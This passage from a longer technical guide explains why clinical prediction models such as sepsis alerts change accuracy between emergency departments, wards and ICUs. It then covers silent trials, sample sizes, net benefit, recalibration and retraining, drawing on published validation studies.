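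Definitions also depend on testing. Sepsis-3 dates a case from when staff take a culture or give antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspects doesn't count as a case. Suppose 10% of patients on each of two wards truly have sepsis, and a model's AUROC is 0.85 on both. One ward recognises every case and the other misses 40% of them at random. On the second ward, the recorded rate is 6%, so the model appears to overestimate risk by two-thirds. The measured AUROC falls only to about 0.84, because the missed cases make up just 4% of the patients recorded as free of sepsis.

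However, cases are seldom missed at random. If staff order cultures because of the same fever and fast pulse that raise the model's score, the infected patients they miss will tend to have low scores. The measured AUROC can then be too high.

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) attribute part of the Epic Sepsis Model's poor result in an early outside test to that test's more careful definition of sepsis. They note that inputs can also differ between sites. Two hospitals may file the same laboratory test under different codes or report it in different units, so the model receives the wrong value or none at all. A condition can also be a mixture of subtypes, some easier to predict than others, so a model can do better in a new setting because the easier subtype is more common there.

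### When treatment has already begun

A model can look accurate because it detects care that staff have already started. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the analysis included only scores from before treatment. If emergency staff start treatment before such a model has enough data to give a high score, and ward staff start later, the model would appear to differ in accuracy between the two settings even if it responded to patients in the same way.

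Version 2 did better on this test. Under Sepsis-3, leaving out scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC, but leaving out scores from after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The researchers conclude that the model lost no significant accuracy when limited to scores from before staff recognised sepsis, but a lactate order is often the first sign that someone suspects it. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate analysis, which suggests that the patients in it had a higher sepsis rate. This change in patients may explain some of the fall in AUROC.

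Differences in treatment can also make a prediction that is correct in one setting dangerous in another. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted death among hospital patients with pneumonia. Patients who also had asthma were more likely to survive than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to the ICU. The developers wanted to use the model to choose patients who could safely go home, where those with asthma would not get that care. They had stated their assumption that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home, but some later discussions overlooked it. The model was accurate for patients who received hospital care but could not predict what would happen without it, and testing it on more hospital patients would not have revealed the problem.

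### One hospital, service by service

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) examined a sepsis model and its inputs in different parts of a 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca, Spain. The data covered 218,715 episodes of care, and a specialist team confirmed each sepsis case at the time. The researchers trained the model, BIAlert, which averages many decision trees, on data from the whole hospital and then tested it separately in four environments.

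| AUROC for sepsis | Emergency department | Surgical wards | Medical wards | Critical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIAlert | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.880 | 0.857 |
| NEWS | 0.792 | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.459 |
| qSOFA | 0.631 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.459 |

BIAlert performed best in every setting, and the researchers describe its performance as robust. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 between the emergency department and critical care, close to the fall of 0.14 at Mass General Brigham. The difference between the two kinds of ward was more than half as large, so the level of care can't fully explain the changes in accuracy. Medical wards may be harder because many of their patients have chronic diseases or infections that already disturb the same measurements.

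The researchers also tested 61 measurements one at a time. In the emergency department, 58 of them differed significantly between episodes with and without sepsis. In the ICU, only 23 did, and these did not include heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation or blood pressure. Lactate was the only measurement that differed significantly in all nine services. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, did not differ significantly in the infectious diseases service, where most patients would be expected to have inflammation anyway.

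These counts exaggerate the contrast, because a measurement is less likely to reach significance in a small service even when it is equally informative there. Pooling the services can also hide a relationship. A standard consciousness score was significant in eight of the nine services but not across the hospital as a whole.

The critical care results need particular caution. The published sensitivity, specificity and PPV imply that sepsis occurred in about 73% of critical care test episodes and about 21% of all test episodes, compared with 5.4% of the full cohort. The critical care comparison group was therefore small, and BIAlert's AUROC there could plausibly lie between 0.75 and 0.95. The AUROCs of 0.459 for NEWS and qSOFA are also compatible with chance. The analysis used data from the 48 hours before the team confirmed sepsis, so the high AUROCs partly come from recognising patients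 who were already visibly ill.

### Separating case mix from predictor effects

Case mix is the distribution of patient characteristics and severity in a population. Predictor effects are the relationships between the inputs and the outcome, such as how much low blood pressure raises the risk. If only the case mix differs in a new setting, the model may already be as accurate as possible there, but if the predictor effects differ, a model with different weights could do better.

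An analyst can estimate how much of a fall in AUROC the case mix explains by calculating what the AUROC would be in the new setting if the model's predicted risks were correct. The analyst simulates an outcome for each patient from the predicted risk, so that a patient with a 10% risk has the event in about one simulation in ten. The analyst then calculates the AUROC against the simulated outcomes and averages it over many repetitions. If the predictions are too high or too low overall, the analyst should correct their average before simulating.

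Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in the ICU, and its expected AUROC in the ICU, given the narrower range of predicted risks there, is 0.84. The narrower range then accounts for 0.06 of the fall. The other 0.08 has other causes, such as changed predictor effects, wrong inputs or a different definition of the outcome.

The calibration slope gives related information. To obtain it, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread out by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Two invented ICUs with the same AUROC show the difference:

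| | ICU A | ICU B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Spread of predicted log-odds within each outcome group (s) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| AUROC expected from the predictions | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Calibration slope | 1.0 | 0.56 |

In ICU A, patients are more alike than in the emergency department, and the model's predictions reflect that. In ICU B, the predictions vary as widely as they did in the emergency department, but the actual differences in risk between patients are smaller than predicted. A patient predicted to have six times the typical odds of sepsis actually has about 2.7 times the typical odds. The AUROC alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

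A low slope has other possible causes. One is overfitting, where the model has learned chance patterns in its training data. Its slope will then also be low among patients from the original setting who were left out of training. Another is severity that the record doesn't capture. If doctors admit patients to the ICU partly on a general impression of how sick they are, those patients differ in a way the model's inputs don't measure, and the change in case mix looks like a change in predictor effects.

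To find out which inputs relate differently to the outcome in two settings, the analyst can fit the same model in both and compare the coefficients. If blood pressure has a large coefficient on the ward and almost none in the ICU, the analyst can then compare ICU patients with and without vasopressors. The analyst can also give more weight to the emergency patients who resemble ICU patients on the recorded inputs, then recalculate the AUROC in the reweighted group. If it falls to the ICU's level, recorded differences in case mix are enough to explain the change. Reweighting fails when the settings hardly overlap, as with outpatient clinics and ICUs, because no clinic patient resembles someone on a ventilator.

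Occasionally, fixing a model shows why it failed. Lasko and colleagues describe a system that read three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommended whether to refer the patient. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on another. The system first mapped the layers of tissue, then recognised disease from the map. Retraining only the first stage on scans from the new machine cut the error rate to 3%, which showed that the relationship between tissue and disease had held and the problem was in how the system read the images. Most models that use health records do not have separate stages like these, and Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much each cause contributes to failures in general.

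### From symptom to cause

The table lists problems that a hospital may notice after a move, with a likely cause and a first check for each.

| Visible symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls, calibration slope near 1 | Patients' risks are closer together | Compare the observed AUROC with the one expected from the predictions |
| AUROC falls, slope well below 1 | Predictor effects have changed, or the model is overfitted | Test on unused patients from the original setting, then compare input weights between settings |
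| AUROC near 0.5 from the first day | Wrong codes or units, or an input that never arrives | Trace the inputs of several patients from the chart to the model |
| Risks too high for everyone, AUROC similar | The outcome is rarer, or staff record fewer of the cases | Review the charts of high-scoring patients with no recorded outcome |
| Risks too low for treated patients only | Treatment hides abnormal values | Compare predicted and observed rates with and without vasopressors or ventilation |
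| More false alerts per true one, specificity unchanged | The outcome is rarer | Recalculate PPV from the new outcome rate |
| Too many alerts, specificity lower | Patients without the outcome look sicker, or staff measure them more often | Compare each input among patients without the outcome in both settings |
| AUROC falls when only scores from before treatment count | The model responds to what staff have done | Look for inputs based on orders and medicines |

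Several causes can act together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. Input errors are worth checking for first because they are quick to find and can change accuracy in the same way as almost any other cause. Outcome definitions are worth checking next because the AUROC and calibration slope mean little until the same event is counted in both settings.

Alerts can also increase simply because a threshold suits a different mix of patients. Across all encounters at Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity, and 21% of encounters reached it. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. Even at that threshold, 36% of them would have triggered an alert, and about four in five of those alerts would have been false.

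## Testing a model in the new setting before use

It is safest to find out that a model doesn't suit a new setting before staff see its predictions. A hospital or clinic can start by writing a plan and comparing its own data with the developers' data. It can then run the model on live patient data with the output hidden from staff, measure the results in each unit, and decide whether to use the model by criteria set beforehand.

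### Why a published validation is not enough

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no model should be called simply "validated", because patients differ between places, staff measure predictors and outcomes differently, and both patients and measurements change over time. A favourable external validation therefore shows only that the model performed well in one place during one period.

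In one example, a model predicted death among covid-19 patients in 24 groups from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but in a new group it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths could range from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred in one hospital and about half as many as occurred in another.

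Another example is EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. At the start of a ten-year period in Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

No number of tests can prove that a model will work in the next hospital, but Van Calster and colleagues argue that good results from dozens of varied places would still be reassuring, and that tests in many places show how much performance varies. They advise testing a model locally before using it, monitoring it afterwards and updating it when necessary, particularly if its calibration is poor.

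*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) included a test at a different hospital. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the different hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The average may overstate the loss a little, because when a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers used the one that did best on the original data.

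Of the 84 studies, 70 used the MIMIC or eICU datasets, and 36 used no other data. The review covers only ICU models tested in other ICUs. There appears to be no comparable count of how often developers test an ICU model on a ward or a hospital model in a clinic.

### The written plan

The plan should state the setting, the patients, the prediction time and the action that follows a high score. For a sepsis model, it might read: "The model covers adults on the medical wards who are not already taking antibiotics. It runs every 15 minutes. When the score passes the threshold, a nurse assesses the patient within 30 minutes, and the software then mutes alerts for that patient for eight hours."

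The accuracy figures that matter depend on what staff do with the model's output. If a nurse goes to the bedside after each alert, the hospital needs to know how many alerts are followed by sepsis within hours. If staff only add patients with high scores to a watch list for the rest of the stay, accuracy measured over the whole stay is more relevant.

The developer should already have published part of this information. Papers that follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, should describe the target population, the model's purpose in the care pathway, its intended users, and how the setting, patients, predictors and outcome differ between the development and test data. Journals can require authors to follow the guideline, but it is not law. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires the instructions for software sold as a medical device to state its intended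 purpose, patients and users. In the US, a 2024 federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified health record software to disclose the intended use, patients and users of the predictive tools they supply, along with known unsuitable settings. In December 2025, the government proposed removing that requirement. A hospital can make the same disclosures a condition of purchase even if the law does not require them.

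With the plan written, the hospital can use its past records to compare its data regime with the developers':

| Property | What to calculate in both datasets |
|---|---|
| Length of record | Hours or years of data before each prediction, and the share of patients whose record is shorter than the look-back window |
| Measurement frequency | Readings of each input per look-back window, and the age of the latest reading |
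| Missingness | Share of patients without each input, and the outcome rate with and without it |
| Outcome rate | Cases per patient and per prediction, using the same definition and horizon |

If the developer can't supply these figures, the hospital can't tell how much its patients' records differ from the training data, so it has to rely more on the live test.

### Running the model silently

In silent running, the model scores current patients while its output is hidden from the staff who treat them. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the patients' treatment or outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as other names for this practice.

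A test on archived data is quicker, but an archive contains information that was not available when the model would have run. Laboratory results can be filed under the time the blood was drawn rather than when they were reported, and a nurse may not enter a 10:00 pulse until 13:00. Diagnosis codes are often added after the patient has gone home. Staff also correct records later. If a laboratory reports a high potassium level and then withdraws it because the sample was damaged, the live model may use the false result, while the archive holds only the correction.

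*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of such differences at the University of Michigan. The team's model predicted each day whether a patient would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They built it with data from a research archive, which received the data one to seven days after staff entered them. For live use, they had to build a second data feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

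The model ran silently on 26,864 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on archived data from the year before, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, which chance does not explain.

The cause could have been either a change in patients and care or the new data feed. To separate the two, a hospital can rerun the model on the same patients' archived records once the archive is complete. Any difference between the live and archived results for the same period comes from the data feed, and any difference between the archived results for the two years comes from changes over time. Ötles and colleagues found that the data feed caused most of the loss.

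Late data can also change which of two models is better. In *Development of a machine learning model*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) forecast how many intensive care beds a London hospital trust would need after planned surgery. One model used routine clinical data, and a larger one added booking forms and notes from pre-surgery assessments. These additions were 85% to 95% complete in the archive but 45% to 55% in live use, because staff had not yet filled them in.

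At the largest site, the larger model had a smaller typical error than the simpler model on archived data (0.98 beds against 1.10), so anyone relying on that data would have chosen it. In the silent run on live data, its error was larger (1.37 against 1.28), and the simpler model did better at all three sites. The run lasted only three weeks and included 81 intensive care admissions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

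In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which ones have a blockage that needs surgery. The AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, where the model labelled every kidney as blocked. The team first suspected that the AUROC fell because the new patients were younger and had problems with a different kidney, but adding age and side to the model raised it only to 0.51. The cause was the change in file format from JPEG for the original images to PNG for the new ones.

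Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84, which restored most of the model's ability to rank patients. But the threshold chosen during development did not suit the new patients. It gave a specificity of only 26%, compared with 69% in the original test.

Silent runs reveal a loss of accuracy in only some cases. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model that predicted short or long stays at a London children's hospital performed as expected for six months. In *DEPLOYR*, the AUROCs of 12 models at Stanford were generally several percentage points lower in live use. Careful preparation may not prevent such a loss. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, the developers matched their live inputs to the archived ones but still found differences after the switch.

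Hospitals have no standard procedure for running a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most of the evaluations reported AUROC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians at the site had found. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, also describes the methods as variable and not yet standardised.

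At a minimum, the software should store every score with the time and the input values it used. Without those values, the hospital can't rerun the comparison with the archive or trace a wrong prediction to a late or missing input. A clinician should also review the charts of some patients with high scores and some with low scores, because the recorded outcome may be wrong too.

### How many patients the test needs

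A common rule is to test a model on at least 100 patients who have the outcome. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) repeatedly tested six models on samples of different sizes. It supported that minimum and recommended 200 or more. To include 100 patients with the outcome, a hospital needs a total of 100 divided by the outcome rate, which is about 500 patients at a rate of 20%, 3,300 at 3% and 33,000 at 0.3%.

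Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this only a starting point, because the precision of a test also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary. They ask researchers to decide how precise each result must be, calculate how many patients are needed for each, and use the largest number. The calculation requires the expected outcome rate, AUROC, calibration and distribution of predicted risks.

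In one worked example, a model predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorate. Estimating its AUROC precisely required testing it on 347 patients, and estimating the ratio of observed to predicted cases precisely required 423. A precise estimate of the calibration slope required 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. If only 100 patients in the test deteriorated, the observed rate at a given predicted risk could vary by 20 to 25 percentage points from one test to the next, even if the model was perfectly calibrated. With 949 patients, the variation was 5 to 15 points.

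For rare outcomes, a hospital can need far more patients than the old rule requires. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted cases as the square root of (1 − rate) ÷ (patients × rate). The rate is the proportion of patients who have the outcome. If the true ratio is 1, a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 requires roughly 385 × (1 − rate) ÷ rate patients.

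| Outcome rate | Patients for 100 events | Patients for a ratio precise to about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 1,540 |
| 3% | 3,300 | 12,400 |
| 0.3% | 33,000 | 128,000 |

*P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of ovarian cancer surgery, used the same target, which required 1,538 patients at an outcome rate of 20% and 18,839 at 2%.

These numbers are hard to reach in a single unit. A 30-bed ward where patients stay for five days on average admits about 2,200 patients a year. If 3% of them have the outcome, the ward would need a year and a half to record 100 events and nearly six years to admit 12,400 patients. Scoring each patient repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because 90 scores from one patient contain much less information than one score from each of 90 patients.

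Events accumulate faster in an ICU, but testing a model there may require more of them. Riley and colleagues found that estimating the calibration slope requires a larger sample when patients' predicted risks are closer together, as they often are in intensive care.

A hospital can shorten the test by pooling similar wards. It can also estimate accuracy from several years of archived records, using only values that had arrived by each prediction time. It can then use a shorter silent run to check that live inputs and scores match those from the archive. Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer another way to reduce the number of patients needed. They treat the model's expected performance as uncertain and ask how much a larger study would improve the decision about whether to use it. In their covid-19 example, this required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

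### What to measure in each unit

In their guidance on performance measures, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. If the model issues alerts, the hospital should also report the number of alerts per day. It should report each of these separately for the emergency department, wards and ICU, because the model can do harm in one unit even when its average performance is good.

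None of the statistical measures can show on its own that a model is worth using, because they don't account for the consequences of errors. According to the same guidance, the threshold for action should be based on a medical judgement about those consequences.

Many studies instead choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. For a well-calibrated model, that threshold equals the outcome rate. Using it means accepting 32 false alarms for each case found on a ward where 3% of patients develop sepsis, but four in an ICU where 20% do, a difference few hospitals would choose deliberately.

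Net benefit, which subtracts weighted false alerts from true ones, makes the trade-off explicit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, derive the weight from the lowest risk at which staff would act, called the threshold probability. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine false alerts for each true one:

Net benefit = true alerts per patient − false alerts per patient × [threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)]

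The model's net benefit has to be higher than that of assessing everyone and higher than zero, the net benefit of assessing no one. In this invented example, the threshold probability is 10% in both units. The model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% on the ward, and a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60% in the ICU.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ward | ICU |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 30 | 200 |
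| True alerts | 18 | 140 |
| False alerts | 97 | 320 |
| Net benefit of the model | 18 − 97 ÷ 9 = 7 | 140 − 320 ÷ 9 = 104 |
| Net benefit of assessing everyone | 30 − 970 ÷ 9 = −78 | 200 − 800 ÷ 9 = 111 |

On the ward, the model has a net benefit of 7 per 1,000 patients, equivalent to finding seven sepsis cases with no false alerts. Its net benefit in the ICU is much larger, but assessing every ICU patient would be better still. This is because the model gives no alert for 540 of the 1,000 ICU patients, and 60 of them (11%) have sepsis, above the 10% risk at which staff wanted to act. If a hospital with nine ward patients for every ICU patient calculated net benefit for both groups together, it would get 17 per 1,000, better than assessing everyone or no one, and would miss the problem in its ICU.

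Staff may disagree about the right threshold, so researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. For a model that diagnoses ovarian cancer, clinicians from several countries agreed on a range of 5% to 40%.

Net benefit doesn't show whether staff have time to respond, so the number of alerts per day also matters. A model that runs every 15 minutes makes 2,880 predictions a day on a 30-bed ward. If 4% of them reach the threshold, the ward gets about 115 alerts a day. Muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after an alert limits the total to at most 90, which is still nearly four an hour.

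### The Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems

The largest outside test of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model shows how much these measures can vary even between sites that follow the same method. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each health system had trained the model on its own past patients. The researchers set a separate threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

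| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
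| PPV per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases removed by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there. As at Tufts, the PPV per prediction was far lower than the PPV per stay. Over four hours, staff would have had to respond to between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case.

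The last row affects how to read the sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore discarded these scores and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, since they had no usable score. If these patients are counted as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%, and at the other sites to between 48% and 54%. Many of them were probably visibly ill on arrival, so a warning might have added little, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of all sepsis cases would be overestimating it.

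The AUROC was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, where more sepsis began in the emergency department, than at Michigan and Oregon. This fits the results by unit at Mass General Brigham, but four sites are too few to show why the AUROC differed. Michigan and Oregon also contributed only large specialist hospitals, where sepsis was more common and patients stayed longer, while Emory and MetroHealth included community or safety-net hospitals. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, although a smaller share of its sepsis began in the emergency department than at Emory. The researchers did not report accuracy separately for emergency departments, wards and ICUs.

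The new model was also live during the study, because the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off for a silent test. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

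### Deciding by criteria fixed in advance

The same model at the same hospitals had a PPV of 2% or 26%, depending on the site and the way of counting. With several units, thresholds and horizons to choose from, a hospital that looks at the results first can nearly always find a favourable figure. It should therefore write its criteria into the plan before the silent run starts. For a ward sepsis model, they might be:

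- The number of observed cases is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the number predicted.
- Net benefit at the planned threshold is higher than that of assessing everyone or no one.
- The ward gets no more than six alerts a day after muting.
- At least half of the patients who develop sepsis trigger an alert before staff order cultures or antibiotics.

The hospital can choose the exact limits, but each should follow from the planned action. For example, it could set a limit of six alerts a day based on how many extra assessments the ward's nurses can carry out. A minimum AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 has no such basis, and Van Calster and colleagues reject cut-offs like these as unscientific.

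The plan also needs a rule for uncertain results. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as a commuter would take the bus route with the shorter average time. This is reasonable when the options require similar amounts of money and staff time, but installing a model requires extra of both. A hospital that has seen only 20 cases of sepsis may learn more by extending the silent run. It can set a minimum number of events for each unit and delay the decision there until the unit reaches it.

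The hospital should apply the criteria to each unit separately. If a model passes in the emergency department but fails in the ICU, the hospital can start using it in the emergency department and keep it in silent mode in the ICU.

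## Recalibrating, retraining or building separate models

A hospital can often adapt a model that fails its test in a new unit. The options range from changing the alert threshold to building a new model. The table lists them, starting with those that need the least local data.

| Change | Local data needed | What it repairs | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold | A few weeks of scores to count alerts, and some outcomes to estimate missed cases | Too many or too few alerts | Wrong risks, poor ranking |
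| New intercept | About 100 patients with the outcome | Risks too high or too low for everyone | Risks too extreme or too moderate, poor ranking |
| New intercept and slope | Several hundred patients with the outcome | Risks too extreme or too moderate | Poor ranking |
| Retraining | Usually thousands of patients | Inputs that now relate differently to the outcome | Information that nobody records |
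| Separate model for each setting | Enough for retraining in every setting | An outcome, horizon or set of inputs that suits only one setting | Too few cases in small units |
| One model trained on all settings | Comparable records from every setting | Too few cases in any one setting | Inputs that change meaning, unless the model also knows the setting |

None of these changes fixes a broken data feed or a badly defined outcome, and recalibration can hide such an error without removing it.

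### Changing the intercept

The usual recalibration formula works on the log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here a is the intercept and b is the slope. If b stays at 1, changing a multiplies every patient's odds by the same amount, so the AUROC doesn't change.

If the hospital knows only the outcome rates in the two places, it can calculate the change directly:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the outcome in the new place ÷ odds of the outcome in the old place)

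In an ICU where 20% of patients have the outcome, the odds before seeing a patient's data are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If a model from that ICU predicts a risk of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the patient's data have raised the odds fourfold. On a ward where 3% have the outcome, the odds start at 3 to 97. The same data raise them to 12 to 97, which is a risk of 12 ÷ 109, or 11%. In the formula, a is the natural logarithm of (3/97) ÷ (20/80), or −2.09.

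| Predicted risk in the ICU | Risk on the ward after the change |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 33% |

When a hospital uses the model only for alerts, changing the threshold has the same effect as correcting the predicted risks. If staff want to act at a risk of 10%, the hospital can correct the risks and alert at 10%, or leave them uncorrected and alert at 47%. But a corrected risk means the same thing in every unit, so the hospital can use one threshold wherever staff would act at the same risk.

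### Why the calculation often fails between a ward and an ICU

The direct calculation assumes that patients with the outcome look the same in both settings, and that patients without it do too. This is often untrue when the settings are a ward and an ICU. ICU survivors may have abnormal results that are rare among ward survivors, and treatment can make very sick patients' results look normal.

In this invented example, a model uses only lactate. Lactate is high in 60% of the patients who die, both in the ICU and on the ward. It is also high in 40% of ICU survivors, but in only 10% of ward survivors. The death rates are again 20% in the ICU and 3% on the ward.

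| | High lactate | Normal lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk predicted by the ICU model | 27% | 14% |
| After the direct calculation | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Actual risk on the ward | 15.7% | 1.4% |

The direct calculation gives 23 expected deaths per 1,000 ward patients, but 30 occur. The hospital could instead choose the intercept that makes predicted deaths match observed deaths. That corrects the total but raises the predicted risk for patients with high lactate to only 5.8%.

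In this case, high lactate is a stronger warning sign on the ward, so a slope of 3.2 and a suitable intercept would make both predictions correct. But a slope multiplies the weight of every input by the same amount. If the model also used age, and being old doubled the odds of death in both places, the model with a slope of 3.2 would predict a ninefold increase instead. Strengthening one input without changing another requires retraining.

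A hospital should estimate the intercept from local outcomes whenever it can. With 100 events and mostly low predicted risks, the 95% confidence interval for the change in odds extends about 20% either way. Estimating the slope requires more data. In the covid-19 example from Riley and colleagues, it required more than twice as many patients as estimating the intercept.

### Retraining on local patients

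An older Dutch study, *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023), shows what retraining can achieve. It tested Pacmed Critical, a tool certified for sale in the EU that estimates a patient's risk of returning to the ICU or dying unexpectedly within seven days of moving to a ward. The tool is meant to help doctors decide when to discharge patients from intensive care. Its developers built it at a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78.

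The researchers tested it at Leiden University Medical Center, where 577 of 10,052 ICU admissions (5.7%) had the outcome. Patients at the two hospitals were similar in age and weight, but Leiden had more planned surgery and shorter ICU stays, and used different record software. On admissions from 2018 and 2019, the original model's AUROC was 0.72.

Retraining the model on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 raised the AUROC to 0.79, and adding two more years of training data brought no further gain. The Leiden team also added inputs, such as the ICU specialty and measures of illness severity, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from new weights and how much from new information.

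The retrained models still needed recalibration because they underestimated risk overall and their predictions were too extreme. The team corrected them with isotonic regression, which replaces the straight line in the recalibration formula with a series of steps. It groups patients with similar predictions and gives each group its observed outcome rate, merging groups so that the rates never fall as predictions rise. After this, the slope was 1 and the intercept 0. Isotonic regression automatically produces those values on the patients used to fit it, so a hospital using it should check the result on later patients.

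At a threshold of 10%, the retrained model had a net benefit of 0.015, equivalent to finding 15 future readmissions or deaths per 1,000 discharges with no false alarms. It did better than the original model at nearly every relevant threshold.

### Moving models between four ICU databases

Another older study, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* by Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, moved deep-learning models between four databases from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the US (MIMIC-IV and eICU), with 334,812 ICU stays in total. The models predicted death in the ICU once, after 24 hours. Every hour, they also predicted acute kidney injury and sepsis over the next six hours.

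The largest fall in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model that moved from the Dutch database to eICU. The Dutch patients were mostly surgical and 18.6% of their stays involved kidney injury, whereas the eICU patients were mostly medical and the rate was 37.9%. A fall this large is unusual; the average loss at a different hospital was 0.037 in the 2025 review of ICU models described earlier.

A model's AUROC can also hold steady in a new dataset even though a locally trained model would do better. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 on the same kind of patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there are enough patients, even if the hospital plans to use the imported one.

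Training on the three other databases together often worked about as well as training on whichever single database transferred best. This is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which database that will be. But the combined models often overestimated risk, so they still needed recalibration. The researchers also tried five training methods designed to make models transfer better, but none consistently beat ordinary training on the combined data. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss database from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in the other three.

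Newer results support retraining when measurement habits change, but it is less clear whether local training helps in general. In Pike's 2026 experiments, retraining on thinned records made testing patterns useful again. The gap between the locally trained versions of the Epic Sepsis Model and the one at Tufts may also reflect differences in hospitals and methods.

### The case for a model of its own in each setting

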